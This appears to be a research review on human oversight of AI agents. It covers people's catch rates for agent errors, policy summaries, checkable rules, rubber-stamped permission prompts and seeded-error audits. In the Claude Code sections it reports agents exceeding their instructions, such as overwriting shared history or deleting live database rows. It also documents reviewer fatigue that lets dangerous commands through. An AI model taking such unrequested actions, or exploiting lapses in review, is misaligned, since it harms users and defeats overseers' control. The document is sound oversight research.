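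A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, and if they had fixed three defects instead of one, the difference could easily have been chance. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

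Learning about their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants saw which of their first three solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks concerned the requirements, and they were better at recognizing a defect when they saw evidence of it. One participant had believed that all three solutions were fine, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect a trap. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the improvement, since every participant received this feedback and there was no comparison group.

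### Confidence as a warning sign

If reviewers felt unsure when they were about to miss an error, a company could send the doubtful cases to a second person. The third Microsoft study gives some support to this idea and then takes it away. Participants rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7:

| Judgment | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
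| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People using the ordinary trace were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. A second reviewer who checked the low-confidence acceptances would have found many of the errors with the ordinary trace and few with the new interface. The confidence averages for wrongly accepted answers are based on only eleven judgments per interface, and the interval for the increase in confidence runs from almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) to a very large effect (1.88).

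The silent-defect experiment had a similar result with more participants. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and they handed in 34 of those (79%) with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.5 on the refund task, where most people succeeded, and 4.1 on the task with the merged classes, where almost everyone failed. Confidence hardly changed after participants saw their own failures at the halfway point, although they caught more defects afterward.

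The largest sample of programmers, 86, comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and developers can use one to check what a program does without reading all of it. The researchers showed the programmers short functions with assertions written by language models and asked whether each assertion described the function correctly. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

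The errors were easy to miss in a quick reading. In one example from the paper, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion was supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. If a list contains 5 twice and no other close pair, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion raises a false alarm. In think-aloud sessions, ten programmers often compared the assertion with the documentation phrase by phrase, which can miss an error like this one because the assertion mentions all the right things.

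Written explanations did not improve the programmers' judgments overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A summary that accompanies an agent's work could have the same effect, although this experiment did not test agents' reports.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence. In the silent-defect experiment, participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on the defects they caught and 3.49 on those they missed. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who gave high ratings in general did not check more than others. A manager may therefore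 learn more by asking a reviewer "what did you test?" than "how sure are you?", though the researchers did not try this.

### How far these results carry

A retailer cannot learn its own catch rate from these experiments. Catching 13 of 24 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters, and even that range wrongly assumes that the 24 judgments are independent, when each participant made several. The catch rate also depends more on the task than on the interface. In one experiment, with the same people and tools, the share of silent defects caught ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks that nobody could settle from one screenshot, which probably made errors harder to find than they are in routine work.

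People may find more or fewer errors in a laboratory study than they would at work. Participants in a study about checking have a reason to expect errors, so they may look harder. But mistakes have few consequences for them, and one programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need much effort. A person who approves real payments may be more careful, or may be less careful because they have two hundred to approve that day.

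Some of the agents are also out of date. The second Microsoft study used answers from GPT-4o, the third used GPT-5, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to catch. If newer agents mostly stop making obvious errors, a larger share of the remaining errors may resemble the silent defects, which don't depend on any model's age because the researchers wrote them. No experiment has yet compared how well people catch the errors of older and newer agents.

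In every experiment that measured both, people were better at accepting right answers than at catching wrong ones. This result is hard to dismiss because different teams found it with web searches, exam problems and code. Part of the gap comes from a tendency to say yes, since someone who approves everything accepts every right answer and catches no wrong ones. The results on confidence are less consistent. With the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right, so overconfidence may depend on how a tool presents the work.

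A moderate catch rate can still be useful. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 refund decisions are wrong, and that the retailer's reviewer performs as participants did with the ordinary trace, stopping 13 of every 24 wrong decisions and 2 of every 24 right ones. The reviewer would stop about 11 of the wrong decisions and miss nine, reducing the error rate among approved decisions from 2% to 1%. The reviewer would also stop about 82 right decisions, so only about one objection in eight would be justified. But half of the answers in that study were wrong, and a reviewer who sees one error in fifty decisions may become less careful. In interviews before the silent-defect experiment, one regular user of AI tools described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it to work unchecked once it seemed to be doing a good job.

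## Summaries made of example episodes or written rules

A manager deciding whether to approve a deployment needs to know how the agent behaves in general, and judging one trace at a time is slow. Watching a few selected moments of the agent's behavior, or reading the rules it follows, is quicker. Researchers have studied both kinds of summary mostly in simple games, where an agent guides a frog across a road or a robot around a grid.

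### Moments when a lot is at stake

In 2018, Amir and Amir, in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a way of summarizing an agent's behavior automatically, to familiarize people with what it can and can't do. It works on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error to collect as much reward (such as game points) as they can. Many of these agents have a Q-value for each action in each situation. This is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will go on to collect if it takes that action now. The method scores each situation, or state s, by the gap between the best and the worst action a:

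$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

It then shows a short video clip around each of the states with the largest gaps. Here is an invented example with a frog that can move in four directions:

| Situation | Up | Left | Right | Down | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grass | 52 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 3 | 2 |
| Car coming from the left | 60 | 5 | 58 | 55 | 55 | 2 |
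| Last log before the far bank | 90 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

If there is room for only one clip, the rule picks the car. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a variant that subtracts the second-best value instead. That variant would pick the log, because the frog has three good ways to avoid the car. A small change in the formula can change which clip the viewer sees.

With either formula, the viewer never sees the grass, although the frog may spend most of its time there. The summary would leave out a habit that wastes a little reward at every step. A handful of clips also can't show how often anything happens.

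A more serious problem is that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. If an agent can't see a car, or hasn't learned that cars are dangerous, it will value all four moves about equally, so the gap between their Q-values will be small and the clip will probably be left out. Although the clips are genuine recordings, they are therefore unlikely to show the agent's blind spots.

### Moments when two agents disagree

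Two agents can also act alike in their most important moments and differ everywhere else. Amitai and Amir therefore built summaries from the states in which two agents would act differently. One agent plays the game, and at every step the program checks which action the other would choose. When the choices differ, the program lets the second agent take over for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds the game to where they diverged.

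To rank the disagreements, the program puts both agents' values on a scale from 0 to 1, adds up their values for the place where each path ends, and compares the totals. Suppose the first frog ends up on a log that the agents value at 0.8 and 0.7, and the second on a riverbank that they value at 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.5 and 0.7, so the disagreement scores 0.8. A disagreement about which side to pass a car on would score close to zero if both paths led to the same place.

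Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that guided a frog, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Participants saw either clips of the two agents disagreeing or separate highlights for each agent, and tried to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs. Those who saw highlights struggled, even when one agent scored twice as high as the other. Some called the best agent indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs. Those who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs, but they were not significantly more confident or more satisfied with what they had seen.

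In a second experiment, 45 people judged the driving styles of agents on a simulated highway, and the results were less clear. Disagreement clips did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because every highlight of one agent happened to show it in the same lane. In another comparison, the disagreement clips showed a cautious agent with no traffic in its lane, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was. With only five clips in a summary, chance details like these can determine what a viewer concludes.

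Viewers also have to predict what the agent will do in situations that no clip shows. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, describe two ways to do this. A viewer can assume that the agent will do what it did in the most similar example, or can work out what the agent is trying to achieve and predict from that. In an experiment with 147 people, they found that people generalize differently in different settings, and that choosing examples to suit the viewer's approach can improve predictions. Clips that help viewers predict the agent's behavior in one task may therefore mislead them in another.

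### Text written by a language model

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaced the clips with text. In its main test, agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a grid. A program described each step of 50 episodes in words, and GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, summarized the agent's behavior from these descriptions.

In the first of two tasks, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then compared the text with a set of highlights; 75.5% preferred the text. In the second task, each person saw only one kind of summary and chose which of three short videos showed the agent it described. Both groups did better than guessing. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly on any of the three questions, and neither group was more accurate on all three. On one question, the people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

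Participants liked the text partly because it included reasons. One had seen the agent turn unexpectedly and wrote, "The summary explains why." But GPT-4 Turbo had only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the text was inferred from the agent's behavior.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports how well the text matched the judgment of graduate students who work with such agents. The claims scored 0.84 on average, with a confirmed claim counting as 1 and a partly correct claim as 0.5. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", though the claim's wording would not have warned an ordinary reader of a problem.

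Other claims were too favorable or went beyond the evidence. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that one agent, which could see only a small patch of the grid, identified keys and doors efficiently and used them correctly, but that agent failed to unlock the door in 23% of test episodes. In a more complex game, the model described an agent's behavior as highly consistent after reading descriptions of only five episodes.

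### Summaries of several agents working together

When several agents share a job, a reader also needs to know who does what and in which order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarizes the behavior of teams of simulated robots, such as a rescue team that treats victims and puts out fires. A fixed procedure turns the robots' records into a diagram of tasks, with arrows pointing from earlier tasks to later ones. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. Because the procedure only rearranges the records, it can't invent a task the way a language model might.

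This method presented the diagrams as a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules. Twenty people answered six questions with it and six with separate flowcharts for each robot. A typical question was whether one task always had to come before another. Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new method and 3.1 with the flowcharts. They knew their scores before they rated the two methods, but rated the new one significantly higher only for completeness. In a second study, 21 people used short written answers to questions such as when certain robots would do a task. The new method improved their predictions and all seven of their ratings.

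These studies measured how well people understood a summary but did not plant errors for them to find. The summaries showed only the three most common plans from 100 episodes. In a larger simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so a summary showing three would have left out the other 97.

Together, the studies show that people's opinion of a summary is an unreliable guide to how much it helps them:

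| Comparison | People | Opinion | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement clips and highlights, frog game (Amitai and Amir) | 74 | No significant difference in satisfaction | Better with disagreement clips |
| Text and highlights (Admoni and colleagues) | 192 | 75.5% preferred the text | No significant difference |
| Team summaries and flowcharts (Boggess and colleagues) | 20 | Team summaries rated higher on one measure of seven | Better with team summaries |
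| Two kinds of written answers about a team (Boggess and colleagues) | 21 | New answers rated higher on all seven measures | Better with the new answers |

### Rules that a computer can check

With clips or prose, a reviewer has to guess what the agent will do in other situations. An exact rule avoids this by setting limits on everything the agent may do. Engineers write such rules, called formal specifications, in languages such as signal temporal logic, and a computer can check whether a course of action obeys them.

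Suppose a robot wins a game by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one space of a red opponent. Someone proposes this rule:

$$G_{[0,20]}(\text{distance to red} > 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{at the goal})$$

G means "at every step in this interval", F means "at some step in this interval", and ∧ means "and". A robot that brushes past the opponent at step 25 and reaches the goal at step 28 obeys the rule but loses, even though the rule looks right. A computer can confirm that the robot obeyed the rule, but somebody has to notice that the rule permits a loss. Engineers call this second task validation.

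In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people, including some experts in formal methods, 30 cases each from a game of capture the flag. For each case, participants had to say whether a rule guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to obey. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, but half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

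Participants usually concluded that rules guaranteed a win, even when the rules allowed a loss, which is the case a reviewer most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People preferred English translations of the rules to formulas, but the translations didn't make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty.

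A follow-up experiment by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), reported in *STL*, tried to make people examine the rules more actively. In it, 55 people each judged ten rules, this time only as valid or invalid. One group simply judged the rules. The other two groups first had to draw paths that obeyed the rule, and they needed three winning paths to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software also checked that each path obeyed the rule.

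| Group | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with a check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, so people spent about twice as long for little or no gain. Confidence was not significantly related to being right in any group. The lean toward approval didn't recur, perhaps because the task was different.

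The paths that people drew help explain the errors. When a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to draw three winning paths that obeyed it, but three wins can't show that the rule prevents every loss. One participant took a better approach by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the rule would stop it.

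### Why a checkable rule can still mislead

A reviewer can also draw a false conclusion from a correct report when the rule is written in everyday language. Suppose the refund agent's rule is "no refund may exceed the price of the order", and the agent pays $40 twice on a $40 order. Each payment obeys the rule, so a program that checks payments one at a time correctly reports no violations. A manager who took the rule to limit the total would wrongly conclude from that report that nobody received too much.

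Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how students and researchers with experience in a related logic misread it. They point out that software does not protect against this kind of mistake, because it applies a rule as written even if the writer meant something else. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is easy to understand, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

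### From simple games to language-model agents

The methods for choosing clips don't transfer directly to language-model agents. They can write any command or sentence, and they usually have no stored value for each possible action, so a program can't subtract the lowest value from the highest. A retailer would need another measure of what is at stake, such as the size of the refund.

Comparing two agents is easier to adapt. Before an update, the retailer could run the old and new versions of the refund agent on the same past requests, with payments switched off, and have the manager read the cases they decide differently. This would be a good way to see what the update changes, but it would not reveal mistakes that both versions make, and two versions of one product may share many of them.

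The gap between liking a summary and learning from it probably carries over. In the experiments on web agents, people also felt that a new interface helped them find problems, even though it had not made them significantly more accurate. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4 Turbo and may now write more accurate summaries, but a reader would still need the underlying record to tell a true sentence from an invented one.

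The results on written rules are harder to generalize. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their accuracy figures to real work, where people have more practice, some idea of how often a system fails, and more to lose from a mistake. A refund manager also knows refunds far better than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar game. But the game was simpler, with a small board, opponents that never moved, and an exact definition of winning. A policy for a language-model agent usually contains words such as "reasonable" that no program can check without further definition.

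Both teams suggest giving people concrete cases along with the rule. Hurley and colleagues propose that software search for behavior that only just obeys the rule and show it to the reviewer. For the refund rule, such a search might turn up the second $40 payment. A manager would recognize that payment as a mistake much more easily than they would notice the gap in the rule's wording. Neither team has tested whether adding cases raises accuracy.

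## How to tell whether approvals are rubber-stamped

Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to a refusal. The approval rate is the easiest sign of it to collect. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Anthropic suggested that many users click through permission prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it.

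### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose two people at the online retailer each review a different set of 1,000 refunds that the agent proposes, and 30 in each set are wrong. One person reads every case, and the other refuses 30 at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds refused (of 30) | 27 | 1 |
| Right refunds refused (of 970) | 3 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

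The ideal approval rate depends on how often the agent proposes something wrong. If one in 1,000 proposals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The later figure of 97% could mean that users had become less careful, that the agent had become safer, or both.

The rejected plans are hard to interpret for the same reason. They show that users of this product do say no, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach. Most single commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so users have less reason to refuse them.

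*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that acceptance also looks the same whether people agree with a machine after thinking for themselves or just follow it. Telling the two apart takes other information. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, which estimates Catalan prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The second figure makes the low disagreement rate more concerning than it would be alone.

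An approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both).

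Asking people how carefully they review is not much better. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One respondent said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

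### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure how often people refuse a command they should refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were joining a coding study but weren't told which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

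The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
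| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check stopped 937 commands on its own. Allowing the testers to stop commands too would have raised the total to only 943. People were a poor backstop in this experiment because they caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

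### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic paid for the study and published it to support a change to its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A more serious limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no files to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also lacked the main advantage a user has over an automated check, which is knowing the intent behind the instructions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented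 to. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A tester working on a stranger's code might be less likely than that user to notice that the overwrite went beyond the request.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how individuals differ. It also doesn't show the same person getting tired, because the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Some of those who had already answered 50 prompts may have got that far by clicking quickly. If so, the fall is partly due to who they were rather than how many prompts they had seen.

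Anthropic's account also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the testers refused. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing danger. The earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so its high catch rate didn't come from blocking nearly everything.

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In Yan's simulated day of email, travel and purchases, people who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. But 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, compared with one among dozens in the Claude Code study, and the prompts described each action in everyday language. Participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow.

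*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked the requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. People with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and were more accurate overall than people working alone. The 13.6% is therefore evidence about a particular kind of prompt and setting, and a company can't assume its own reviewers do as badly or as well as any of these groups.

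### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

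These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an average session. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The shares above would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions but cause slightly more harm overall. If the systems had flagged equal numbers, auto mode would have caused less than half as much harm as manual mode.

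Users could also choose their mode at the time. People working on important live systems may have preferred manual approval, and there would have been more to damage in their sessions in either mode. The comparison is useful supporting evidence because it comes from real work and agrees with the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Measuring a company's own reviewers

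A company can run its own version of the experiment by placing seeded errors, which are known bad items, among real ones and measuring the reviewers' catch rate, the share of those errors they stop. The retailer could add a few wrong refunds to the ordinary queue each week, with a safeguard that blocks payment if a reviewer approves one.

A newsletter from the company TinyFish gives three conditions for testing reviewers with seeded items. The items must look like real work, or reviewers will spot the test. The company running the test must track each reviewer's results separately, because a team average can hide one person's decline. The test must also run continuously, since people may behave differently on a day when they know they are being watched.

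The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the answer must be. Suppose the retailer expects a catch rate p of about 90% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points (d) with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

One reviewer who sees two seeded errors per working day would need more than three months to review 138 cases. If the true catch rate is near 50%, the same precision requires about 384 cases. The formula treats the cases as independent, so 138 copies of the same mistake would provide much less information than 138 different ones.

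Showing that a reviewer is doing badly takes far fewer cases. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss five or more out of ten only about 0.2% of the time. Five misses in ten seeded errors are therefore enough to reject a claim of 90%, but not to establish the true rate.

A company can get nearly any catch rate it likes by choosing easy or hard errors to test reviewers with. In the silent-defect experiment, reviewers caught most examples of one defect and almost none of another. The company should therefore report results separately for each type of error. It should also use cases that reviewers would agree are wrong. For example, Yan counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as going too far, but participants approved the call 98 of the 109 times they were asked. Many of them may have wanted the agent to make it.

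Review times can help if the company knows how long a proper review takes. A reviewer who approves a 200-word case summary after two seconds can't have read it. But people in Yan's study spent only about eight seconds on each short prompt and still blocked most of the bad actions. A long review time is even weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been answering email.

Refusals need checking too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). To measure both, the retailer could have a second person judge all the refused refunds and a random sample of the approved ones without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. It could then take the percentage of wrong refunds that were refused and subtract the percentage of right refunds that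 were refused. The careful reviewer in the first example scores 90% − 0.3%, or almost 90 points. The careless one scores 3.3% − 3.0%, or about zero, as would anyone who refuses at random or approves everything.

### Asking less often

If reviewers are missing a lot, the obvious remedy is to ask them about fewer things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and uses a thought experiment to compare two ways of supervising the same coding agent. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but one who has already approved hundreds of harmless actions is likely to approve a harmful one too. TinyFish's newsletter cites a real case from a hospital where a new records system increased drug alerts sixfold, and the share of the most severe alerts that staff accepted fell from 100% to 8.4%.

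Yan's results show that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and asked people about the rest. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

| Who decided what to ask about | Prompts per person | Bad actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every action needed approval) | 18.0 | 59.6% |
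| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 categories, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They approved two thirds of the bad actions they were asked about, and felt about as much in control as the other groups did. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out that writing rules helps over a long working day.

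In the group with the model, an automated check asked participants to decide on the actions it flagged instead of blocking them. It flagged all seven bad actions and three that the task required. Blocking all ten would have stopped every bad action but also 3 of the 11 required ones. The participants let 97% of the required actions through, but they also approved 46% of the bad ones. Their review was useful for correcting the model's false alarms but much less useful for stopping the bad actions it had caught.

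Another way to ask less often is to predict the answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it was confident. But the system learns what people would allow, and the study found that people often allow too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. A system trained on approvals that people gave because they were tired would learn to approve automatically.

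### Reviewing plans

Users can make one decision about a plan instead of many about commands, and they usually have more information when they make it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that plans and displays of file changes give users the most information, and the bare commands in ordinary prompts give the least. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans also suggests that people engage with them.

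People can approve a bad plan too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors, and people judged these less accurately than the two sound ones. A plan also can't show a dangerous command that the agent chooses only after approval. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action, and the agent did something the practitioner hadn't expected. Plan review is therefore better for catching a misunderstood request than for catching a mistake in carrying it out, which needs a separate check.

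### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A company can try to prevent this by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. TinyFish's newsletter describes Paige Prostate, an FDA-authorized tool for examining tissue slides. The pathologist records "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" before the tool shows its finding.

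Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI system's assessment. In the first, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave assessments that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across the experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before making their own judgment. *Who Goes First?* (2022) also found more anchoring among veterinary radiologists who saw an AI tool's findings first, but hardly any anchoring on findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal.

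Reducing anchoring doesn't always improve decisions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites a study that found no significant difference in accuracy between judging before and after seeing the AI's advice. It also cites studies in which experts who judged first used AI advice less, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. An analysis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests this happens because judging first can bring people's overall reliance on AI closer to the right level without helping them recognize when the AI is more accurate than they are.

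To judge first, a reviewer of the refund agent would read the customer's request and the policy, choose to pay or refuse, and only then see the agent's decision. This takes about as long as doing the work without an agent, so it would be practical only for large refunds or a random sample. It hardly suits command prompts, because a user can't say in advance which command the agent ought to run. But if the retailer records reviewers' judgments before and after they see the agent's decision, it can count how often they abandon a right answer for the agent's wrong one, which it can't learn from an approval rate.

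### Prompts that force people to think

Recording a judgment first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were wrong a quarter of the time. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The results for identifying the right ingredient were:

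| | No AI | AI suggestion with explanation | Suggestion with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging from the averages, right answers fell from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Accepting many unnecessary refusals to prevent one bad payment makes sense for $50,000 refunds but not for $5 ones.

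People also tended to trust and like a design less if it helped them resist wrong suggestions, so popularity is again a poor way to choose a design.

The evidence for forcing people to question plans is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues asked some participants to identify the assumptions behind each plan, and asked others what would happen if a step changed. Participants asked about assumptions accepted fewer errors than those asked the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than those asked no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. They recommend the assumptions question based on the unadjusted results, but a company should test it before adopting it.

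A simple warning is easier to give but may do very little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified patterns with the help of a system that gave wrong advice on one type. People who had been told about its errors got 32% of those patterns wrong, compared with 35% for people who had not. People with no AI advice got 4% wrong.

### When a person improves on the machine

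*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether to keep a person in the decision. It combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (both figures are Hedges' g).

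The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). The paper illustrates this with one study that used the same design for three tasks, and gives figures for two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
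|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

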